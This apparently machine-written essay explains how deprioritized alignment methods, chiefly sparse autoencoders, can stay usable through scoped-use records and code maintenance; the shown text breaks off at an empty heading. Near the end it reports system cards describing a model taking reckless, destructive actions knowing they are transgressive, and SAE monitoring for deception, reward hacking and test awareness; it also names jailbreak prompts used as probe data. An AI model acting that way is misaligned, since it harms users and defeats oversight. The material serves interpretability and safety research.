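# Keeping deprioritized alignment methods available for their remaining uses

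## What is left of a method when a research group steps back from it?

An alignment method is a technique for making AI systems safer or easier to understand. It is deprioritized when a research group stops or sharply cuts its fundamental research on the method without declaring it useless. Typically the method has fallen short of some large hope, but it may still do smaller jobs well enough, and those jobs are its residual value. To keep the method available for them, somebody has to write down what it is still good for, keep its code working, preserve whatever the research produced, and check now and then whether the original judgment still holds.

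The sparse autoencoder (SAE) probably has one of the fullest public records of any deprioritized alignment method. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal computations. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* that they were cutting back on SAE research. They published the experiment along with the decision, and many of their SAEs were already public, so outsiders can see fairly exactly what the team gave up on and what it kept.

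### What a sparse autoencoder does

At every layer, and for every token (a word or a piece of one), a language model computes a long vector of numbers, its activations. These must contain whatever the model has worked out about the text so far. Reading the vector one neuron at a time works badly, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One hypothesized cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, or weighted combination of neurons. The directions overlap a little, which does limited harm as long as few of the concepts appear at the same time.

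If that is roughly right, one can try to recover the directions. An SAE is a small network that attempts this in two steps. Its encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries into a much longer vector $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ with $M$ entries, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from the few entries that are left. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*:

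$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is one learned direction, or latent, and the matching entry of $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ gives the amount of that latent in $\mathbf{x}$. The function $\sigma$ produces the zeros. In Gemma Scope, the suite of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its open-weight Gemma 2 models, $\sigma$ leaves a value alone if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, and every latent has its own learned threshold. (Anthropic's papers say "feature" where the DeepMind team says "latent". The DeepMind team keeps "feature" for the concepts that the model itself is supposed to use, since whether the two coincide is an open question.)

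Researchers train an SAE without specifying which concepts it should find. Afterwards, people or another language model read the texts on which a latent is most active and write a short label for it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

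Training minimizes a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term counts the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. If $\lambda$ were zero, the SAE could use thousands of latents at once, which would be hardly easier for a person to interpret than the raw neurons. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active on each token, but they account for less of what the model computed. Lieberum and colleagues measure this loss by replacing the original activations with the reconstruction as the model runs and recording how much worse the model then predicts text. The losses are sizable. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. The reconstructions explained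 at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so as much as a third could be missing. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents never became active over a sample of ten million tokens.

Researchers still had large hopes for the method. Bricken and colleagues wrote that a good decomposition could let people monitor a network for a particular feature, or change its behavior predictably by turning features up and down. Lieberum and colleagues mention fixing hallucinations and preventing deception by autonomous agents as possible uses. The most ambitious hope was that the latents would be the canonical set of the model's true concepts, complete and clearly defined, so that researchers could understand a model by reading a list of them.

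### The experiment of March 2025

Nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare an SAE's output with, so an SAE can score well on reconstruction and sparsity without anybody knowing whether it has found anything useful. Smith and colleagues therefore looked for a task that they could describe without mentioning interpretability, and on which a simpler method, called a baseline, could compete. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to serve the ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible.

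They chose to test the detection of harmful intent in user prompts, with a linear probe as the baseline. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is high. It needs labeled examples but takes very little compute to train. A standard dense probe can use every entry of the activation vector, while the SAE probes could use only a single latent or a small number $k$ of them.

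The team expected the SAE probes to do better than dense probes on unfamiliar data. A dense probe has plenty of capacity to learn spurious correlations in the training set, whereas a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should mostly learn the concept itself. The most important test was therefore out of distribution, on prompts of a different kind from the training prompts.

For training, they took harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, two public datasets. They added jailbreaks, wordings designed to make a model comply, to some of the harmful requests: a prompt known as AIM, a role-play, a "cocky genius" persona and an adversarial suffix. Other prompts put alarming text inside an innocuous task, such as counting its words. The out-of-distribution set came from other sources and included two jailbreaks absent from the training data ("evil confidant" and one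 by the jailbreaker Pliny) and new innocuous tasks, such as listing synonyms. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 out of distribution. They labeled each prompt by what the user wanted, whether or not the model would have refused. All the probes were applied to Gemma 2 9B IT, an instruction-tuned model with nine billion parameters, and were most reliable at layer 20.

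The dense linear probe's AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing) was 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution. Probes on a single latent did much worse and could not fit the training set. Probes on five latents closed most of the gap. With about twenty latents, the probe fitted the training data and passed the in-distribution test, but it transferred distinctly worse to the new prompts than the dense probe did, although the team had predicted it would transfer better.

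Smith and colleagues then checked whether they had tested SAEs fairly. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained without real chat transcripts, so the team retrained some from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned others. Both approaches helped, and fine-tuning closed about half of the gap to the dense probe. Further variations on the training procedure made no significant difference.

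To help explain the gap, the team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ instead of on $\mathbf{x}$. If the SAE had kept everything relevant, these probes should have done equally well. They scored 0.0018 lower on the in-distribution test, but out of distribution they scored 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with fine-tuned ones. So the SAE was discarding some information about harmful intent, which hurt the probes mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

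This result is limited evidence because the baseline scored 0.999, so the task could show SAEs tying or losing but not winning. The team would have counted a near-tie by a different method as encouraging. SAEs also helped the dense probe they were compared with. In an early look at the latents that best separated the two datasets, the team found one for question marks and learned that only the Alpaca prompts contained questions. The team removed such differences before the comparison; otherwise, the dense probe might well have learned them.

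A commenter on the post raised a more basic objection. Latents are a nearly linear function of the activations, with some information lost, so a sparse probe on latents starts at a disadvantage. And if the model's notion of harm differs slightly from the labelers', an SAE could describe the model correctly and still do worse on the labels. Smith and colleagues concede part of this. They say "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have struggled, and they count that as a possible fundamental problem for the method. The SAEs may instead have missed some of the right concepts or learned them badly, which better training might fix. Smith and colleagues guess that both problems contributed.

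A linear probe is still a better starting point than an SAE for anyone who wants to flag harmful prompts and has labeled examples. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues called their own result disheartening but not enough by itself to change course. They changed course because other projects had also reached similar results on other tasks: further kinds of probing, unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) and steering (changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs). Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied probing over many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and their companion post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, describes a recurring pattern. SAEs would look promising, the researchers would search hard for a strong baseline,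 and the advantage would vanish. This evidence is not fully independent, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both this study and the one by Smith and colleagues.

The decision was worded more narrowly than its reputation might suggest. The team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research on understanding and improving SAEs, but would keep SAEs in its toolkit. Of the uses it still expected to work, it was most enthusiastic about exploratory debugging, where a model does something strange and nobody yet has a hypothesis. Another was finding spurious correlations in datasets, as with the question marks. It also saw "signs of life" in auditing models, generating hypotheses about labeled text, and unlearning for image-generating diffusion models. The team would consider returning to fundamental research if an important and tractable direction appeared, or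 if somebody made significant progress on the core problems. In the post, it also gave advice to people continuing SAE research and guessed that the field had over-invested in it.

An SAE used to study a dataset need not come from the model one cares about, because it is the data being studied. Smith and colleagues suggest running a dataset through a model like Gemma 2, which has a full set of SAEs, before using it to train a larger model that has none. This matters for preservation because an old SAE on an old model can stay useful after everyone has stopped using the model for anything else.

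In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described SAEs as a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but said that a researcher who already knows what to look for does better to build a dataset for it. The team added that it had never thought SAEs useless, only not useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. Although it had stopped trying to make fundamental improvements to the method, the team released Gemma Scope 2 that same month, with SAEs and related tools for every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) gave a "surge of recent work using SAEs" as their reason. Other researchers have since used the suite. For example, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses it to study what fine-tuning changes inside a model.

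### Refuted, deprioritized, retained

People often run together three quite different things that can happen to a method.

People usually make several claims for a method, and evidence against one need not count against the others. Results in March 2025 went against the claim that sparse probes on SAE latents generalize better than dense probes, and the team later wrote that it seemed "by and large" false. The team was equally doubtful that SAEs, at least in their current form, would yield a canonical list of concepts. Neither finding is evidence against the claim that looking through latents is a quick way to notice something odd in a dataset. Even the refutation of a specific claim can depend on how researchers used the method. For example, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) offers a partial rebuttal of a well-known negative result on steering.

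Deprioritizing a method is a decision about people's time. It depends on a group's alternatives and on what the group wanted from the method, so two groups can see the same evidence and decide differently without either being mistaken. In the discussion under the March post, for example, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks wrote that many people had valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that needs interpretability to be exhaustive and highly accurate, and that those people should change their views considerably. He had always treated SAEs as a fancy kind of clustering with some connection to the model's mechanisms, and the news was much less bad for that purpose.

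Keeping a method for a narrow use implies that it helps there, and that claim needs its own evidence. The evidence for SAEs is weaker than one might like. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find spurious correlations, but then got similar results by reading the texts on which an ordinary linear probe was most active. Smith and colleagues accept this, and suspect that with more time they could have found the correlations they reported without SAEs too. The remaining argument is convenience, since SAEs that already exist offer a quick way to find such problems.

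SAEs are in all of these conditions at once, for different claims and different people, so they are easy to misreport. Someone who takes "deprioritized" to mean "refuted" will not try an SAE when a model misbehaves in a way that nobody understands. Others may make the opposite mistake and infer that the original hopes are intact because a laboratory still releases SAEs. Google DeepMind (2025), announcing Gemma Scope 2 to the general public, described it as a microscope for language models and looked forward to interventions against jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy. Someone who read only that announcement would probably not guess that the team had cut its research on the underlying method nine months earlier.

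### How a use disappears without a refutation

A method can become unusable for a narrow purpose even when the evidence for that use is as good as ever. The most mundane cause is code that stops working. An SAE needs software to attach it to a particular model at a particular hook point (a named place where a tool can read or change activations). The download page for one set of SAEs in Google's new *Gemma Scope 2*, for example, directs users to load them through a separate library, SAELens, using a release name and an identifier that is usually a hook point. If the library changes its naming, or stops working with the current version of the software that runs the model, users can't load the SAEs even though the weights are intact. The remedy is to maintain the code and test it by loading a known SAE and comparing its output with stored values.

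The weights can also be lost, along with the services built around them. Hugging Face hosts the Gemma Scope files, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, hosts the interactive demo, so access depends on organizations other than the one that trained the SAEs. Losing a linear probe would hardly matter, since anyone with the labeled data can train another. But Gemma Scope took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes of activations in the process (a pebibyte is a little over a million gigabytes). Few groups outside industry could repeat that for occasional debugging. The weights, labels and data should therefore be kept with more than one host, under a license that allows copying, as Gemma Scope's does.

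When a research group steps back from a method, people leave and take with them the knowledge of which layer to try and which sparsity level to pick, along with ideas that nobody has finished testing. One such idea, in the March post, was a training penalty against latents that are active on too many tokens. Responding to criticism, the team said they would probably have checked it more carefully if they had been continuing with SAE work, but that they preferred releasing it to leaving it unpublished. The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 nevertheless use a frequency penalty with the same purpose, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. All six people who wrote the suite's technical paper had also signed the March post, so the people who needed the half-tested idea had come up with it themselves. A small continuing research agenda keeps at least a few people with this knowledge in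 practice.

People also tend to remember a shortened version of the verdict. The March post's title begins with "Negative Results", and the uses the team expected to survive appear far into a long text, between a discussion of other groups' findings and advice on future work. A reader could easily come away with "SAEs don't work". The post is also less finished than a document of record should be, with two unfilled placeholders, one of them where a link to supporting results in an appendix should be. A record of scoped uses gives people something more accurate to remember, because it lists the tasks for which the method is still recommended, with the evidence, the limits and a date. The record needs a date because the verdict rests on a comparison of one generation of SAEs with one set of baselines on one model, and once any of those has changed, re-testing is the way to find out whether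 the verdict still holds.

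## How should the remaining uses be written down?

Someone who comes across SAEs in two years while investigating a misbehaving model or a suspicious dataset will want to know whether SAEs help with their problem, which SAE to download, and whether a cheaper method would work. One page per use is enough if it gives the task, the model and layer, the exact version of the artifact, the result, the baselines tried, the known failures, the cost, the date and a contact.

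Each entry must describe the task narrowly enough that its claim could be shown to be wrong. "SAEs for probing" is too broad. Smith and colleagues used SAE latents in two similar ways. They ranked latents by how well each one separated harmful from harmless prompts, which exposed flaws in their data. They also built classifiers out of the best latents, but these classifiers performed worse than a linear probe. An entry that treated the two uses as one would mislead people about both.

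The model and layer matter because results can change a lot between nearby layers. In the Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a probe on the small model Pythia-70M reached 93.7% accuracy at layer 1 but only 86.5% at layer 4.

The exact version matters because a latent's number identifies it only within its own SAE. The version includes the labels, which have errors. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a latent that picks out Italian subject matter almost perfectly but is automatically labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the labels for "Italy" would miss it. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes its SAE in about as much detail as a reader could want. The SAE came from the interpretability company Goodfire and was trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B with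 a public set of chat transcripts. It has 65,536 latents, of which 61,521 came with descriptions. The rest may be missing because Goodfire removed many of the harmful features, which anyone searching for harmful content would want to know.

A result is nearly useless without its baselines, because stronger baselines have often erased an SAE's advantage. Listing known failures helps the next person avoid repeating them. The costs of training and running an SAE should be listed separately, because training is expensive and running one isn't. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) lists the large one-time cost of training as an obstacle to its own method. Readers can ignore that cost if SAEs have already been published for their model, but otherwise it may well rule the method out. The date matters most for the baselines, because the language models one could use instead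 of an SAE keep getting better. The contact should be a shared address, since whoever ran the experiment may have left.

Model cards and datasheets are the obvious templates for a record of scoped uses, since most of its nine fields would fit into either. A model card is a short document that developers publish with a trained model, covering its intended uses, test results and limitations. A datasheet does a similar job for a dataset, with more about where the data came from. But both describe an object, whereas a record of scoped uses describes a method paired with a task, and its most important field is the list of possible alternatives for that task. The record also has to make sense without its writers' help, because they write it when they are about to stop paying attention to the method, whereas people write model cards when they are releasing something and expect questions.

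### A worked entry: spurious correlations in a dataset

A spurious correlation is a cue that predicts the labels in one dataset but is unrelated to their meaning. Besides the question marks, Smith and colleagues found other formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets.

Anyone can repeat the procedure with an existing SAE. They run both sets of texts through a model that has one and record how active each latent is on each text. They then subtract each latent's average on one set from its average on the other, sort the latents by the size of the difference, and read the labels of the top ones along with the texts on which they are most active. Many of these latents should relate to harm, but one that responds to closing brackets does not. A line of code can check for that difference without the SAE by counting the brackets in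 both sets.

An ordinary probe can sometimes do the same job. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent that responded mainly to punctuation, which led them to discover that the ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it, too, was most active on punctuation. Apart from convenience, the SAE's one remaining advantage here is that it can show several cues separately, whereas a probe mixes them in a single direction.

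Both of these cases start from two labeled sets. Jiang and colleagues looked for correlations inside a single unlabeled collection, by finding pairs of latents that turn up in the same documents more often than chance would predict. Their measure is normalized pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of documents in which latent $i$ is active, and $p(i,j)$ is the share in which $i$ and $j$ are both active. The score is 0 for independent latents and 1 for latents that only appear together. Most high-scoring pairs are dull, like "dog" and "pet", so the researchers discarded pairs whose labels were close in meaning.

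To test this, they hid ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some were in Croatian and full of emojis, some discussed the rules of baseball in slang, and the others gave conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The SAE recovered all three pairings. A language model asked to list surprising correlations found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the documents. In a set of real internet comments, the SAE's latents for offensive language occurred together with its latents for race, gender and religion. In the training data of the language model Tulu-3, the SAE led the researchers to a math prompt format that makes the model write "I hope it is correct".

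This is probably the best evidence for the use, but it isn't independent, because Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the paper and the March post. The researchers also built the language-model baseline themselves and, to save money, mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model even in 2025. Newer alternatives don't use SAEs. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task. For each pattern, it writes a true-or-false expression that a computer can run on any text. This method should catch patterns such as "ends in a bracket".

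An entry for this use might look as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Find formatting or content cues that separate two labeled sets of texts, or that occur together in one set, before anyone trains on them. The output is a list of suspects for a person to check. |
| Model and layer | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 50 (Jiang and colleagues); Gemma 2 9B IT (Smith and colleagues). The data can come from any source, including other models. |
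| Artifact version | Goodfire's SAE for Llama, with 65,536 latents and 61,521 descriptions; Gemma Scope for Gemma, with the identifier of the particular SAE and the source of its labels. |
| Result | Exposed questions and closing brackets as cues in a harmful-prompt dataset. Recovered three kinds of planted correlation from ten texts in a thousand. |
| Baselines tried | **Simpler methods may find the same flaws.** A linear probe run over general text exposed the full-stop cue (Kantamneni and colleagues). A 2025 language model found the planted correlations unreliably. Try reading a sample by hand, and pattern checks written by a current language model. |
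| Known failures | Some labels are wrong. Some latents respond to a concept in one language only. Descriptions of harmful features may be missing. Finding nothing does not show that the data is clean. |
| Cost | One pass of the model over the data, plus a person's time to read the top latents. For comparing datasets, methods using only language models cost two to eight times as much. Not worth training a new SAE for. |
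| Date | Evidence from February to December 2025; entry written October 2026. |
| Contact | A shared address at the group that maintains the SAEs. |

The entry recommends using an SAE only to people who already have one. This is a much smaller claim than researchers once made for the method, but the evidence can support it.

### Known and unknown concepts

A single rule covering every entry would save a lot of record-keeping. The main candidate comes from Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that SAEs are powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. They call a concept known if the researcher can name it before starting, so that it is an input to the task, and unknown if finding it is the point of the task. An unknown concept can be as ordinary as surprise, since a researcher may not know in advance that surprising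 headlines get more clicks.

They sort the published results accordingly. The known side includes the probing results of Kantamneni and colleagues, a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning steered models better than SAEs did, and an attempt to make a model unlearn dangerous biology. They put two successes on the unknown side. One is a method for generating hypotheses. Given headlines and their engagement figures, it finds latents that predict engagement and turns their labels into hypotheses for further study. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or direct prompting of a language model, and raters found them more helpful.

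The other success comes from work at Anthropic on how a language model composes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, latents were already active for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit", the couplet's eventual last word. The model therefore seems to have planned its rhyme, and the researchers confirmed this by intervening on the latents. Hardly anyone would have thought to train a probe for rabbits at that point in the poem.

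Peng and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether the concept is known in advance. When it is, researchers can work with it directly. A probe on the original activations has more information than one on an SAE's lossy reconstruction, and language models are heavily trained to follow instructions, so asking for a concept works well. These methods don't help a researcher who doesn't know which concept to look for. An SAE supplies a list of candidates that is short enough to search and specific enough to be informative (a latent for animals in general would not have explained the rhyme).

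I think their best argument is about errors, and it applies to the worked entry above. A latent that misses half the texts containing a concept is a bad detector, but it can still make a good suggestion, because once somebody has the idea, they can label the data for that concept directly, without using the activations. The checking stage then catches the SAE's mistakes, whereas in detection or steering they directly affect the result.

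The evidence for the boundary is weaker than the argument for it. Movva co-led both the position paper and the hypothesis-generation study, so the study isn't independent support, and the work on rhyming used close relatives of SAEs rather than SAEs themselves. Simpler methods can also discover unknown concepts. An ordinary probe was enough to reveal the full-stop cue, which was an unknown concept in the position paper's sense.

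Peng and colleagues don't insist on a strict boundary. They leave open the use of SAEs for known concepts, and cite encouraging results there on unlearning in image-generating models, steering with carefully chosen latents, and cost. They also acknowledge that somebody could accept the distinction and still want less SAE research if they think the most important problems involve concepts we already know. So the rule is a reasonable guide to which uses to try first, but it can't replace the individual entries.

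### Discovery, or removing a cue without labels?

Nanda and Marks, who are among the people best placed to write such a record, disagree about what should be in it. In the discussion under the March post, Nanda wrote that "most of the cool applications of SAEs are hypothesis generation and discovery". He leaned towards making this the central focus of the field but wasn't sure. Marks replied that perhaps only 35% of the expected value of interpretability as a whole comes from problems nobody anticipated. He thought most of the value lay in overseeing some part of a model's thinking when no available data isolates that part.

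One of his examples is a model that has learned to tell people what they already believe. Suppose that people's beliefs are correct throughout the training data. A model that reports what people think would then give the same answers as one that reports what it thinks itself, so testing on that data couldn't distinguish them. The problem is known and can be described in a sentence, but there are no labeled examples in which the good and bad mechanisms give different answers, and an ordinary probe would need such examples for training.

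Another commenter doubted that this would come up much in practice, since a group willing to put serious effort into interpretability could put the same effort into creating the data. I don't think the exchange settles this, which presumably depends on whether people can judge the right answer in the hard cases. If they can't, money for labeling won't help much.

Marks's example is SHIFT (Sparse Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), a technique from Marks and colleagues. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. In the training set, every professor was male and every nurse female, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The goal was a classifier that would work on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, without using any labels from that set.

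The first step is to find the latents on which the classifier depends. For a latent $f_i$ and a biography $x$ with the correct label $y$, the quantity of interest is the change in the classifier's error when one sets the latent to zero:

$$\text{IE}(f_i; x) = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x)$$

Here $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. Computing this exactly would take a separate run for every latent, so the researchers estimated it from gradients. They were left with 67 latents across the model. A person then looked at the texts and words associated with each one and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, for example because they promoted female-associated language. The researchers set those 55 to zero to get the new classifier, which they could then retrain on the original biased data to recover some accuracy.

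SHIFT worked very well on this task. The classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows accuracy on profession, accuracy for whichever of the four groups (male nurses, for example) the classifier handled worst, and the later baseline.

| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased set | 61.9 | 24.4 |
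| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Gendered words deleted, layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 91.9 |

Marks knew of only one other technique that could operate under the same restrictions, concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a text by its similarity to a list of concepts. But *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports a much simpler one, which is to delete the pronouns and gendered honorifics from the biographies and train a linear probe on what remains. This works as well as SHIFT with retraining. The post also shows that SHIFT was doing something similar. Of the 55 latents, 10 belonged to the SAE immediately after the embedding layer, where the model has done little more than look up each word. Removing only those 10 gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% on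 the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were removed.

The post attributes the problem to the dataset, which is too simple to test SHIFT properly, and leaves open whether the method would work on a harder one. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had expected and became less confident that SHIFT would work on more complicated cues. He still thought the conceptual argument held, because you can't delete "what the human wants to hear" from a text by searching for pronouns.

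That seems right, but the baseline weakens Marks's side of the dispute more than it may seem to. He had said that he wasn't sure SHIFT was useful for discovering the gender cue, and that the impressive part was removing the cue, once known, without labeled data. Deleting words does that too. SHIFT's remaining advantage on this task is that somebody reading through the 67 latents might have noticed a cue they hadn't suspected, which is discovery, the use Nanda favors.

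Newer work has not really filled the gap. SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, includes a version of SHIFT, and *Aligned Training* (2026) uses it to compare ways of training SAEs. That comparison doesn't establish whether the job requires an SAE. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares its method with SHIFT, again on Bias in Bios, and reports needing fewer features and less computing time, but it doesn't include word deletion as a baseline.

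*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) bears more directly on Marks's claim that almost no other technique has a chance. It proves that, under certain assumptions, one can recover the direction of a spurious factor from the change in a model's weights during fine-tuning, without labels or an SAE. The guarantee does not hold when the factor and the task are naturally related. Even so, an entry for SHIFT written today should list this method as a competitor and describe the use as promising in principle but without a demonstrated advantage over simpler methods.

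Discovery has also had a setback, in an auditing game that Marks helped to run. In these games, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and investigators try to find it. SAEs had looked useful there, but semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning and doesn't need the model's activations, was a good baseline. Marks distinguished this result from cases where a linear probe reveals the same dataset flaw as an SAE, which mostly shift credit from one way of reading a model's internals to another. Good results from semantic search count against the need for interpretability in general, because they show that people can understand the training data without looking inside the model. The entry should therefore state whether each baseline used the model's internals.

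### SAE features in system cards

How people use a method is also evidence of its remaining uses, though weaker evidence. System cards, the reports that AI developers publish with new models, are a good source. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the company's first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability. In 2026, the card for Claude Opus 4.6 listed SAE features, along with attribution graphs and activation oracles, among the methods that Anthropic had "experimented with" as practical tools for investigating the model's behavior.

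The card for Claude Mythos Preview, another 2026 model, seems to go further. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a reader's notes on the card, Anthropic trained an SAE at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find the latents that mattered causally. The labels on these latents included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b*, from the same notes, describes an automated pipeline that periodically sampled transcripts from the model's training and checked them with SAE features for reward hacking, deception, awareness of being tested, and distress.

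In its June 2026 *Claude Fable 5* card, which also covers Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. It also reported that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The card's summary attributes this finding to interpretability in general, so it is weaker evidence about SAEs.

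Together these cards suggest that one major developer still uses SAE features, mainly to find out what a model is representing when it misbehaves and whether it recognizes something it doesn't put into words. That is close to the exploratory debugging that the DeepMind team wanted to keep. The monitoring pipeline, by contrast, targets known concepts chosen in advance, including deception and reward hacking, and Peng and colleagues would expect SAEs to do relatively badly at this. SAEs may still be a sensible choice, because labeled examples of a model's distress are presumably scarce and an SAE provides something to monitor without them, much as Marks would argue. But a linear probe takes little compute where labels do exist, and a developer's use of SAEs doesn't show that they do better. The most useful addition to an entry on monitoring would be a comparison with probes for the same four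 concepts.

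## What keeps the code usable as models and libraries change?

The worked entry above names particular SAEs, but a reader also needs to be able to run them. An SAE itself hardly ages, since the same arithmetic on the same stored numbers will give the same answers in ten years. The trouble comes from the code around it, which runs the language model, copies out its activations, and turns the SAE's file back into a working network.

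### How the code stops working

Researchers mostly run open-weight models through Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library of model code. On top of it they use a tool such as TransformerLens or NNsight, which gives them access to a model's hook points. An SAE library comes next, and the top layer is usually a notebook written for one paper. A change at any level can break the code above it.

New architectures cause the most visible trouble. TransformerLens used to rewrite every model in a common form so the same analysis code would run on all of them. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls this design beautiful in theory, but each new architecture took a lot of work, any difference from Hugging Face's version was a possible bug, and support fell behind the models people wanted to study.

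Names differ between models too. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) gives the example of the list of layers, which is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama. Code written for one will crash on the other, which is a nuisance, but the researcher at least notices the problem.

Changes in a dependency can be worse, because they sometimes alter results without causing a crash. Before version 4.54 of Transformers, a Llama or Qwen layer returned a tuple whose first item was the activations. Since then it has returned the activations themselves. Code that takes the first item of the layer's output now gets the activations for only the first text in a batch, instead of the whole batch. Python raises no error, because taking the first item is valid in both cases. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

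The Transformers library changes often. The *Transformers v5 release notes* describe version 5, released in January 2026, as the first major release in five years, with 1,200 commits since the previous minor release. By late October, the library had reached version 5.22, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The change log in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* shows the kind of repair this requires, such as when a position-encoding setting moved and a function for turning tokens back into text began treating its input differently.

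Staying on an old version isn't always possible either. The compatibility table in the *Transformers 5.0 Migration Guide* for LMMs Engine, a model-training framework, lists Transformers 5.3.0 as the minimum for Qwen3.5 and a version below 5 for LLaVA-OneVision1.5, so no single installation can run both.

Then there is the SAE's own file. The weights don't include the conventions that a user needs, such as whether to subtract the decoder bias from the activations first, whether to rescale them, which hook point they came from, and whether each text began with a special start token. If these facts exist only in the author's loading script, the file is close to useless once that script stops working. Even Gemma Scope, which came with a technical paper, took some fitting. The SAELens change log reproduced in Safety's *Sae-lens* includes a better loader for Gemma 2, a clearer error message for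 wrong identifiers, and an entry that reads "handle hook z weirdness better". (Hook z is a hook point inside the attention layer.)

### One loader for many groups' SAEs

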